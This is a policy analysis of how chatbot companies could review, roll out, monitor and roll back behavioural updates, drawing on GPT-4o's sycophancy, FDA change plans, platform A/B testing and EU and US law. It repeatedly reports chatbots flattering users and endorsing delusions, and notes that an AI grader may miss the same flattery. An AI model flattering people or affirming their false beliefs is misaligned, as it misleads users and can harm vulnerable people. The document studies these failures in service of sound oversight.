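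This division of work makes sense, because a framework for catastrophes might become less effective if it also had to cover tone. The old category might not have caught the GPT-4o problem anyway, since it covered a model's ability to change people's minds, and a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what they already think. But OpenAI moved the risk to the Model Spec when no release test yet enforced the Spec's rule against sycophancy.

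Google moved in the other direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. But it set a high threshold, covering models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm. An update that slightly affects each of a billion people could fall below both companies' thresholds.

### A precedent from medical devices

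The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, such as a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. A manufacturer that significantly changes such a program normally has to apply to the FDA again. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer instead submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application.

In its guidance for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, the FDA asks that the plan describe the changes the manufacturer expects to make, set out how it will develop and test them and what results they must achieve, and assess their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Any other significant change still needs a new application.

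A chatbot company could use the same idea internally. It might agree once that engineers may shorten answers by up to 15%, as long as accuracy on a named test falls by less than 1 point. Engineers could then make several changes without a full review if their combined effect stayed within those limits.

The comparison fails in important ways. A stroke detector has one intended use, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. Doctors can eventually establish whether a patient had a stroke, but no test can show how warm a chatbot should have been with a grieving person. The FDA is also independent of the manufacturer and can refuse a plan, while a chatbot company would approve its own.

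### An invented example: a slightly warmer update

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to sound slightly warmer when people describe a setback. In the written statement, the company specifies that the model should add a brief acknowledgment and point out problems no less readily than before. The same release would let the model draw on older conversations. Because everyone would get the update and it affects warmth and memory, the company puts it in the high-risk group.

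Reviewers collect 4,000 prompts in which a user has a flawed plan or a mistaken belief. They also prepare 5,000 long conversations with simulated users who are lonely, grieving or losing touch with reality. They set the limits before running either test.

| Check | Limit | Old model | First candidate | Revised candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the user's mistake | Fall of less than 2 points | 80.0% | 78.5% | 79.8% |
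| Long conversations with at least one harmful reply | Rise of less than 1 point | 3.0% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| Average length of an answer | Rise of less than 10% | 180 words | 194 words | 190 words |
| Raters who prefer it to the old model | None | Not applicable | 61% | 57% |

On the first check, the old model catches 190 mistakes that the first candidate misses, and the candidate catches 130 that the old model misses. The net loss is 60 out of 4,000, or 1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 2.4 points. The candidate fails because, although the 1.5-point estimate is within the limit, the true loss could still exceed it.

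The update also fails the second check, with a rise of 1.3 points (0.6 to 2.0). To find out why, engineers test the two changes separately. With only the new tone, 3.2% of the conversations contain a harmful reply, and the share is the same with only the new use of memory. Each change would have passed alone, but together they do more damage, perhaps because the model now warmly repeats a user's delusion that was stored in its memory last month.

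The company postpones the memory change and adds training examples in which the model disagrees kindly. The revised candidate passes both checks. It scores between 1.1 points worse and 0.6 points better than the old model at pointing out mistakes, and its rate of harmful conversations is between 0.5 points lower and 0.9 points higher. Raters like it a little less than the first candidate, but the reviewers had agreed that higher ratings could not make up for a failed check.

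One experienced tester still finds the revised model "a bit eager". The person in charge has the team run another 500 conversations about business ideas, finds the model no less frank, and approves the update with a note explaining why. The update then goes to a small group of users, because none of these tests measured its effects on people's lives.

The company would still be accepting some risk. If the best estimate is right, the new model will miss 25 more mistakes in every 10,000 conversations of this kind. The company made a value judgment that a pleasanter tone was worth this risk when it chose a limit of 2 points.

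### Cost, delay and taste

The computing cost would be modest for a large company. If each of the 5,000 long conversations has 40 replies, testing the old and new versions takes 400,000 replies. ChatGPT would produce that many in less than four minutes even if each of its 1.2 billion weekly users sent only one message a week. Paying experts to write realistic conversations and check the automated grading costs more. A small company with a few thousand users could reasonably do much less testing.

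Delay is a more serious objection. OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o came about every ten weeks, so a two-week review would not have been excessive, but it would have delayed improvements as well as mistakes. GPT-5.5 Instant made far fewer false claims than its predecessor on high-stakes questions, so two more weeks of testing would have left users with the older model's errors for longer. Companies can reduce the delay by testing while development continues and by keeping optional changes of tone out of urgent releases, although they can't always separate tone changes from urgent fixes in post-training.

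Critics could also object that a review lets a few employees impose their taste on people who might prefer something else. A reviewer's dislike of exclamation marks, for example, is not a good reason to deny them to a billion users. This risk would be smaller if reviewers had to cite the written statement, a limit or the Spec when they block an update, and if users' preferences determined which of the passing versions is released.

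Requiring a precise complaint would have silenced OpenAI's testers in April 2025, when they had only a feeling that something was off. A vague doubt from an experienced tester could instead trigger a few days of targeted testing, without letting that tester block the release permanently.

Finally, a review can delay fixing a known harm. The August version of GPT-5 Instant gave unacceptable answers in 73% of the hardest mental health conversations, so holding back the October update to study its slightly lower accuracy on trivia could have hurt people. Companies need a faster route for such cases, with a short test before release and the rest of the review within days. Returning to an earlier version could be faster still if that version had passed a full review. The version OpenAI returned to in April 2025 had not been tested for sycophancy either, and it also turned out to be sycophantic.

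## How should an update be released, watched and undone?

The hypothetical update in the previous section passed its review, but nobody had measured its effect on people. The usual next step is a staged rollout, in which the company gives the update to a small, randomly chosen share of users, compares them with people still on the old version, and decides before each increase in that share whether to continue. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI ran one small A/B test of its flattering update and then released it to everyone within two days.

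Staged rollout is standard practice for ordinary software. Researchers have done little formal work on how well it transfers to AI models, according to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), so most of the evidence comes from social networks and search engines.

### Stages and stopping rules

LinkedIn runs more than 5,000 experiments a year, and in 2015 its teams used over 300 different sequences of release stages. *SQR* (Xu, Duan and Huang, 2018) describes a standard sequence of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% and 50% of users. The stages below 50% are meant to limit damage, so teams should pass through them quickly. At 50% the two groups are equal in size, which gives the most precise comparison. Teams stay there for at least a week so the results include weekends and occasional visitors.

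Before each increase in the share of users who get a change, LinkedIn's software estimates the risk by multiplying the size of the effect, the share of users the change affects, and the share who would get it. Suppose a change lowers some measure by 2% and affects half of all users. Giving it to 10% of users would lower the overall figure by 0.1%, and giving it to 25% would lower it by 0.25%. If the limit is 0.2%, the team can release the change to 10% of users but not to 25%. The formula also has minimum values, so that a terrible change cannot pass just because few people have it.

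LinkedIn made two choices that would suit a chatbot poorly. It accepted up to a 20% chance of expanding a change that was too risky, but only a 1% chance of holding back a safe one. And if the result was still unclear after seven days of data, it expanded the change anyway. Those choices are reasonable when a mistake means losing some clicks and the company can spot bad changes quickly. For an update that affects how a chatbot answers people in distress, a company should wait or run a larger test if the result is unclear.

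At Meta, software applies many of the stopping rules. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic checks on every change to the company's code or configuration. Each time a change reaches more machines, the system waits for a set period, then compares the machines that have the change with similar machines that don't. If a measure worsens too much, most systems restore the old version without waiting for a person. The software can skip a check when the group is too small to give a meaningful result.

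Measures like these are guardrail metrics, which must not worsen beyond a set limit, even if other metrics improve. Meta's defaults cover things like crashes, errors and memory use. A chatbot that flatters people would pass all of them, so a behavioral update needs its own guardrails, such as the share of conversations in which the model endorses a delusion.

Guardrails also need to raise few false alarms. KL and colleagues found that engineers stop investigating a check that often raises them. A year of work cut the share of false alarms from 12.1% to 2.7%. One tool they built runs a proposed check on 30 days of old data to see which past incidents it would have caught. OpenAI could similarly test a proposed sycophancy check on its April 2025 update, since a check that does not flag that model is too weak to use.

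*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends that every limited release state explicitly when it should be stopped and who has the authority to stop it. It also recommends freezing the new version during the test, so that users get the same model that passed review.

### How many users does a test need?

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises developers to give a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic and watch it for 24 to 48 hours. That is sensible for a small application. For ChatGPT, this stage would include 60 to 120 million people, and two days would be too short to see most effects on their lives.

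The number of people a test needs depends mainly on the size of the effect. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists (the power). For a shift in an average, the number of people in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the shift in SD, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. For a shift of 0.03 SD, that is 15.7 ÷ 0.0009, or about 17,400 people.

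For an event that either happens to someone or doesn't, and whose rate rises from p₁ to p₂, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 0.07% to 0.08% in people showing signs of psychosis or mania would take about 1.2 million people in each group (7.84 × 0.0015 ÷ 0.00000001).

| Effect of the update | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Users who meet an obvious fault: from 1% to 5% | 280 |
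| Average distress: up by 0.03 SD | 17,400 |
| Users showing signs of psychosis or mania: from 0.07% to 0.08% | 1.2 million |
| The same signs: from 0.070% to 0.071% | 110 million |

A small early stage can therefore catch little besides gross faults. Among 10,000 people on each version, a company would expect seven with signs of an emergency on the old version and eight on the new one, and chance alone often produces a bigger gap. The 17,400 also refers to completed questionnaires, so if 2% of people answer, the company has to ask 870,000 in each group. Those who reply may not be typical.

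ChatGPT has enough users to easily detect every change in the table except the last. One percent of its weekly users is 12 million people. A chatbot with two million users could not reliably detect the rise from 0.07% to 0.08% even if it split all its users into two equal groups, so a small company has to rely more on testing before release and on what larger companies publish.

Checking the results too often increases the risk of a false alarm. A company that looks ten times during a test, and stops as soon as a difference passes the 5% threshold, will raise a false alarm about 19% of the time. Xu and colleagues used a method that sets stricter thresholds to allow for repeated checking.

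A schedule for the slightly warmer update to a chatbot with a billion weekly users might look like this. The figures are a proposal, and no company is known to use them.

| Stage | Who has the update | Minimum wait | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Nobody | None | Changed answers to recent requests |
| Small test | 10,000 people | 2 days | Broken or bizarre answers |
| Early test | 1 million people | 1 week | Common faults, small shifts in surveys |
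| Main comparison | 10 million, against 10 million on the old version | 4 weeks | Rises in rare signs of crisis |
| Wide release | 99% of users | 6 months | Slow effects |

*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026), the source of the replay, describes the release of a conversational assistant. The assistant's engineers first ran the new system on real requests while users still got the old system's answers. They then used it for a small share of traffic and expanded by region and language. Expanding by language makes sense for a change of tone, because a phrase that sounds friendly in English may sound intrusive in Japanese. Releasing to a whole country early would also give some warning of platform-wide effects.

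The main comparison could detect a rise from 0.070% to about 0.073%. LinkedIn's rule would extend the update to half of all users to make the comparison more precise. With a billion users, this is unnecessary and would expose another 490 million people to an update whose risks are still unclear.

The company keeps the last 1% of users on the old version for a long time, as a holdout group, so that it can measure slow effects. The holdout can be small because the company compares it with nearly everyone else, a group so large that it adds hardly any uncertainty. A holdout of about 550,000 people would be enough to detect the difference between 0.07% and 0.08%.

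Holdouts are common at large platforms. Facebook runs thousands of A/B tests a day and keeps a group of users out of all of them to measure the changes' combined effect over time (Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*). A chatbot company would need to decide whether to measure the total effect of its updates or the effect of each one. If it keeps some people on the January version for six months while everyone else gets three updates, it learns the total effect of all three but not which one was responsible. Keeping a separate group off each update would answer that, but would require running several old models at once. Xu and colleagues warn that most of LinkedIn's long holdouts ended without anyone learning anything because nobody had set a clear objective.

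### When a short test points the wrong way

Google found that showing more ads in search results can teach people to ignore them. In a short test, extra ads might seem to raise revenue, but over months people become more or less willing to click depending on the quality of the ads they have seen.

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google separated what people had learned from the immediate effect of the ads. For about three months, one group of users saw the changed ads and another saw the usual ones. Both groups then got identical ads, so any remaining difference between them had to come from the earlier months. The effects on phones were strong enough that Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, with good results for both users and the business.

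A chatbot company could copy this design. After one group had used a warmer model for three months and the other had not, both would use the same version for two weeks. If the first group were still less inclined than the second to take a problem to a friend, the company would know that the effect outlasts the update. X's algorithm likewise still affected which accounts people followed after it was switched off. The drawbacks are that the clearest results come only at the end, and that some people lose a version they had grown used to.

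Google's ads are not an isolated case. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop of 26 experts, including people from 15 online platforms, and collect several examples:

- Facebook began sending people only the notifications that were relevant to them. Time spent on the site fell at first, but after a year it was higher than in the comparison group.
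- YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos. Viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered, and after three months it was above the holdout group's.
- Facebook removed some of the quality rules from a random group's feeds, mainly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. After a month these people saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures. After two years they were less active than other users.

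The experts agreed that a short test nearly always gets the direction of an effect right, and that published examples make reversals like these look more common than they are. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the experts also agreed that reversals cluster in a few kinds of change, including changes to content quality. Making a chatbot more or less frank is closer to adding or removing clickbait than to moving a button. Sigerson and colleagues think chatbot companies may face a similar problem when they adjust a model or its system prompt, though none of their examples involves a chatbot.

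All these experiments also measured long-run outcomes that the companies wanted, such as activity and revenue. A flattering chatbot might keep people coming back for years, and a two-week test would then correctly predict the return rate without showing whether users were better off.

### What to measure instead of return visits

Surveys of life satisfaction probably won't detect the effects of a small update. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) found that even large changes to a feed usually move such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare its "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a six-month holdout, and found no difference in general well-being. A null result like that can still hide a large effect on a small group.

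Narrower questions work better. Meta has asked users whether they experienced particular problems, such as bullying or misinformation, in the past seven days, and platforms have been able to shift the answers to such questions by changing their products. For a chatbot, a company could ask a random sample of people, two weeks after they sought advice, whether they followed it, whether they now think it was good, and whether they talked to anyone else about the problem. A random sample matters because thumbs-up ratings come only from people who choose to give them. Wording also matters. Several platforms got significantly different answers when they asked "Does this post make you angry?" than when they asked whether it would make people angry.

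These survey measures are proposals for chatbots, and nobody has shown that they predict how people fare later. The only way to find out is to run some long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues conclude the same about every short-term measure, and say there is "simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment".

### Watching real conversations

A company can measure a model's behavior much more easily than its effects on people. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), for example, Anthropic took a random million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. In about 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another AI model then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether it pushed back, held its position when challenged, kept its praise in proportion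 and spoke frankly.

Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Users also pushed back more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users pushed back, compared with 9% where they didn't.

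Anthropic used these findings to build training examples for its next models. It then had the new models continue the openings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. On relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Because many other things had changed between the two models, Anthropic could not say how much the new examples had helped.

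A measure like this would be a sensitive guardrail. The sample included about 4,500 conversations about relationships, more than the about 3,400 per version needed to detect a rise from 25% to 28%. A company could run it during the early test in the schedule above and get a result within days.

However, the overall rate can change even when the model doesn't. If conversations about relationships grew from 12% to 20% of guidance conversations, perhaps around Valentine's Day, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 10.5%. Comparing randomly assigned versions over the same weeks avoids this problem, as does comparing rates topic by topic.

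The grader was a version of Claude, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of its judgments by hand. If the grader applies the same standard for frankness as the other models, it could miss the same flattery they do. Transcripts also don't show what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic acknowledged that it could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind, and suggested interviewing people afterward.

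### What a rollback restores

A rollback works best if the company has kept the earlier version running, has rehearsed the switch, and can reverse one part of the system without affecting the others. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* describes a system whose engineers logged each component separately for this reason.

A rollback does not undo what people have done on the chatbot's advice. If the chatbot can act for its users, the emails it sent and the purchases it made also remain. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* recommends planning compensating actions, such as canceling an order, for these cases.

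Errors from the faulty version may also survive in the chatbot's saved memories. If the faulty version agreed that a user had made a great discovery, and the system saved this as a memory, the restored version could treat it as a fact. A company should check memories saved during the fault. It could also tell users which days were affected, so that they can reconsider advice they got then. OpenAI published a general explanation, but no company appears to have contacted individual users about advice from a faulty version.

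### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

Taking a model away can also hurt people. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, each ChatGPT account lost the older models as soon as it got the new one. Willison (2025) pointed out that even existing conversations with GPT-4o opened in GPT-5. Someone could return to a long exchange about a divorce and find that the chatbot's manner had changed since the day before.

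A Reddit post calling this a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes. Its writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that "felt... human", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within days, Sam Altman agreed to bring the model back for paying users. By August 12 it was back in the standard menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal (VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*). Users on the free plan did not get it back.

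On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 (OpenAI, 2026). It said that newer models had better personalities and more settings, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention the model's history of flattery.

The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people wanted the model, since only paying customers could select it. Even so, it would mean 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. Shortly before the deadline, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some of them had tried to build their own versions. They could do this because OpenAI kept selling developers access to GPT-4o. A homemade version may lack the protections that ChatGPT adds around a model, so removing the model could leave the most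 attached users less protected than before.

People who had come to rely on GPT-4o for company had two weeks to adjust, but other users got longer. OpenAI had given three months' notice for the GPT-5 models it retired on the same day, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o inside their custom chatbots until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so people who had built it into their work had about nine weeks.

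Nobody has measured how much harm the removal did. Angry posts show that some people were distressed, but not how many or for how long. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who lost access to AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely, which suggests that losing a chatbot is not harmful on average. But the participants had volunteered, were paid, and knew they would get their access back.

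The protest may also have influenced later updates. OpenAI said that feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than its predecessor on emotional reliance. The users who protest most may be those most attached to the trait the company was trying to reduce.

### Notice, older versions and settings

The amount of notice people get should depend on why the company is making the change. If a version is encouraging delusions, the company should withdraw it at once and explain afterward. An ordinary replacement can wait. Three months' notice, which OpenAI has offered for some models, seems a reasonable minimum for a default that people use every day. During that time, existing conversations could stay on the version they started with.

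Keeping old versions available for longer has drawbacks. The company has to keep running them, and they lack later safety improvements. The people who keep using them are also likely to include those most attached to the old manner. GPT-4o, which people begged OpenAI to restore, was also the model involved in many of the reported mental health crises. OpenAI lets enterprise and education customers turn on some older models, but only for a limited transition period (OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). A similar time limit is a fair compromise for other users too.

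Another option is to let people adjust the new model. ChatGPT now has base styles such as "Friendly" and separate controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A user who misses the old tone can get some of it back without the old model's faults, provided the company tests the settings as carefully as the default. This testing matters because a setting can affect people who never chose it, as happened when OpenAI's "Nerdy" personality spread mentions of goblins to other users.

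Settings do little for people who never open them. On most of the platforms Cunningham and colleagues studied, at most a few percent of people used the ranking controls. Even among engineers, KL and colleagues found that most teams at Meta never changed their service's default health checks.

According to an internal Meta document, 0.72% of people hid the number of likes on posts when they had to opt in. But when hiding was the default, 35% left the numbers hidden, meaning about 65% switched them back on. So most people will change a default if they notice it, dislike it and can easily find the control. A chatbot becoming a little less willing to disagree is harder to notice than a missing number, and many people who did notice would like it. Letting users change a bad default is therefore a weak defense of it.

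### Do users have to agree to be tested?

Everything above depends on giving different people different versions, usually without asking them. The best-known objection concerns an experiment Facebook ran on 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Software hid some positive posts from one group's feeds and some negative posts from another's. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own. The effect was 0.02 SD, and the study measured the words people wrote, which are a rough guide to how they felt.

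The paper caused an outcry. Facebook had not told these people about the experiment or given them a way to decline, relying on the general data policy that everyone accepts on joining. Two of the researchers had ties to Cornell University, but its ethics board did not review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal later published an expression of concern about consent and the lack of an opt-out. Many critics objected most to the experiment's purpose, which was to see whether Facebook could make some people feel worse.

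One reply is that companies constantly change what people see. If Facebook had hidden the same posts from everyone, without measuring anything, it would have affected far more people and probably caused less of a scandal. Meyer, Heck and colleagues tested this reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 people (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, 2019). In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions and can print them on badges or on posters. People found both options acceptable, but often thought it less appropriate to assign patients to them at random and compare the results than to impose either one on everybody.

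This is a good argument for testing an update a company intends to release anyway. Without the test, the same people would still get the update a few weeks later, along with everyone else, and nobody would learn what it did. The argument is much weaker for Facebook's experiment. Facebook wasn't about to launch a feature that hid cheerful posts, so the people in that group faced a risk they would otherwise have avoided. The argument also doesn't show that consent is unnecessary. If releasing an untested update is an experiment too, a company might owe people more openness about both.

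Asking every user to agree to every test would be impractical, and those who agreed would differ from those who refused. A company could instead state plainly that it compares versions, let people opt out, and publish the results. It should ask permission before sending anyone a questionnaire about distress. An experiment that deliberately makes the chatbot worse should require informed consent and an outside ethics review. Holdouts also need a limit. Once OpenAI learned that the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Instant failed most of its hardest mental health conversations, it would have been wrong to keep anyone on that version for a clean comparison.

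If a large company let people opt out of the test and only a few percent did, its results would be almost as precise. But those people would still get the update once the rollout reached everyone. If they differ from other users, for instance by being more anxious, the company would be releasing the update to them without having tested it on people like them.

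## What does the law require when a chatbot's behavior changes?

None of the laws below requires a company to get a regulator's approval before it changes a chatbot's tone. Two European laws can require the company to assess the risks first. American state laws mostly set rules that an update must not break, or let a state sue afterward. Lawmakers wrote nearly all of these laws to address other subjects, such as biological weapons, social media or false advertising, so how they apply to a change of tone is largely a matter of interpretation.

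| Law | Does a change of tone trigger a duty? | Which duty? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | Only if it materially changes the case that the model's risks are acceptable | New risk assessment before release |
| EU Digital Services Act | Only if it is likely to have a critical impact on certain risks (for ChatGPT, from January 2027) | Risk assessment before release |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Rarely | Public report on the model |
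| California's and New York's companion chatbot laws | No, but it may bring a chatbot under the law | Reminders, and a plan for users at risk of suicide |
| State consumer protection laws | No | None in advance, but the state can sue over the result |

### When the AI Act requires a new assessment

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a level the leading companies' largest models exceed. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that hasn't signed must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

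*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a company must repeat its risk assessment. Before releasing a model, the company gives the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. It must repeat the full assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" that explanation. One example in the Code is a material change in the model's "propensities", or tendencies, through further post-training. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release. For lesser changes, it runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance.

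A change in personality can therefore trigger a full assessment, but most such changes won't. The company would have to decide whether the update materially changes a tendency such as flattery, whether that tendency contributes to a systemic risk, and whether the change weakens its earlier argument that the risk is acceptable. In the invented example of the slightly warmer update, the model pointed out users' mistakes 79.8% of the time instead of 80.0%, so the company would decide that the change isn't material and wouldn't need to consider the other two questions.

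For a larger change, the second question is the hardest. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It particularly mentions long exchanges and influence that people can't reasonably detect, both of which fit a flattering chatbot. But flattery that emerges by accident from thumbs-up ratings is not obviously strategic, and nobody targeted the people who receive it. Companies that signed the Code have discussed with the Commission how to define realistic manipulation scenarios, including some involving chatbots, according to the CADE Project's *PAI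 Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a company could argue that flattery doesn't qualify because much weaker models also flatter people. The Code also calls for companies to define levels of risk by what a model can do, but lets them choose whether to consider what it tends to do.

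The duty to reassess depends on what the company knows. If the Code had applied in April 2025, OpenAI could have said it had no reasonable grounds to expect a problem beyond its testers' vague doubts, because it had no release test for sycophancy. The Code partly makes up for this by requiring companies to monitor models after release and report serious incidents. After learning that its model was involved, a company has 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental health.

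The AI Office may learn about smaller changes late. The company's report must include the system prompt, but the Code doesn't require a new report each time the prompt is edited. Companies generally update the reports on their most capable models every six months. At the rate OpenAI once made major updates to GPT-4o, two or three such updates could reach users between reports.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

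The AI Act also bans some manipulation, whatever the size of the model. Since February 2025, companies may not use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The ban might cover a chatbot that a company trained to make lonely people feel guilty for leaving, but it would be much harder to apply to an update that made a model too agreeable by mistake.

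### The Digital Services Act and TikTok Lite

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A threshold based on users suits behavioral updates better than one based on computing power, because a small change matters more when it reaches more people. Article 34 requires these companies to assess systemic risks, including serious harm to people's mental well-being, every year and before they deploy any function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks.

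The Commission has enforced this duty over a single new feature. In April 2024, TikTok launched a rewards program in France and Spain as part of TikTok Lite, a simpler version of its app. Users earned points toward gift vouchers by watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. The Commission suspected that the program was addictive, especially for children, and that TikTok had launched it without assessing that risk. On April 22, the Commission opened a formal case and threatened to suspend the program. TikTok paused it two days later, and in August made a legally binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU permanently.

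The case shows that the Commission can act within weeks on a feature whose effects nobody has measured. But because TikTok settled, the Commission never ruled that the company had broken the law or had to define what counts as a critical impact. The rewards program was also easy to spot. If a company makes its chatbot slightly more likely to prolong conversations, regulators may see no new button or announcement that would alert them to the change.

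The next precedent may involve a chatbot. Grok is already under investigation (*ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, The Irish Times, 2026). The Commission opened that case in January 2026, after Grok had produced sexualized images of real people. One question is whether X assessed the risks of Grok's functions before deploying them.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has until January 2027 to begin assessing and reducing risks, including those to minors, mental well-being and elections, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The company must also pay for independent audits and give outside researchers access to some data. If it fails to comply, the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its global revenue.

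It is unclear whether these duties cover ordinary conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that 159.1 million people in the EU use ChatGPT's search function, but that most people experience ChatGPT as a chat, which doesn't necessarily search the web. They suggest that chat could count as a "related system" of the search engine, which would bring it under Article 34. That seems sensible where one model writes both kinds of answer, since an update that made the model more flattering would affect both. But the Commission has treated parts of a service differently before, when it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging.

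Even if the Act covers chat, OpenAI would be the first to judge whether an update is likely to have a critical impact. Removing emojis surely isn't likely to have one, but changing how ChatGPT responds to people with delusions probably is, given the number of people affected. Making the default tone slightly warmer is somewhere in between, and no decision yet shows where the threshold is.

### California's and New York's laws

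California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

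A new personality might count as a substantial modification, but the developer would still not have to report how much the model flatters people. An update that harmed thousands of users one at a time would fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, because no single incident would be large enough. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows much the same approach.

Both states also have laws about companion chatbots. California's SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like answers and can meet a person's social needs over many conversations. New York's law covers those designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about feelings and carrying on a personal conversation. Both laws require companies to have a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires companies to remind users at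 least every three hours that they are not talking to a human, while California requires such reminders only for users the company knows are minors.

Neither law requires a company to review an update, but an update could determine whether New York's law applies. If a chatbot already remembers its users and discusses their personal lives, a new version that also asks, "How have you been feeling since the breakup?" may meet New York's definition, in which case the company would have to start sending reminders. The company might reply that New York exempts products designed and marketed mainly for research, technical help or efficiency. California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a change of tone is less likely to matter there.

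### Unfair and deceptive practices

American states also have consumer protection laws against unfair or deceptive business practices. These laws have no threshold for computing power or number of users.

A practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former federal technology officials, compares OpenAI's statements with its conduct. OpenAI had publicly promised "rigorous measurement" of risks and told its models not to be sycophantic, yet it released the April 2025 update without testing for sycophancy. OpenAI could respond that its Model Spec describes a goal and doesn't guarantee every answer. Suing companies over such statements could also discourage them from publishing standards for their chatbots, because a company can't be accused of breaking a standard it hasn't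 published.

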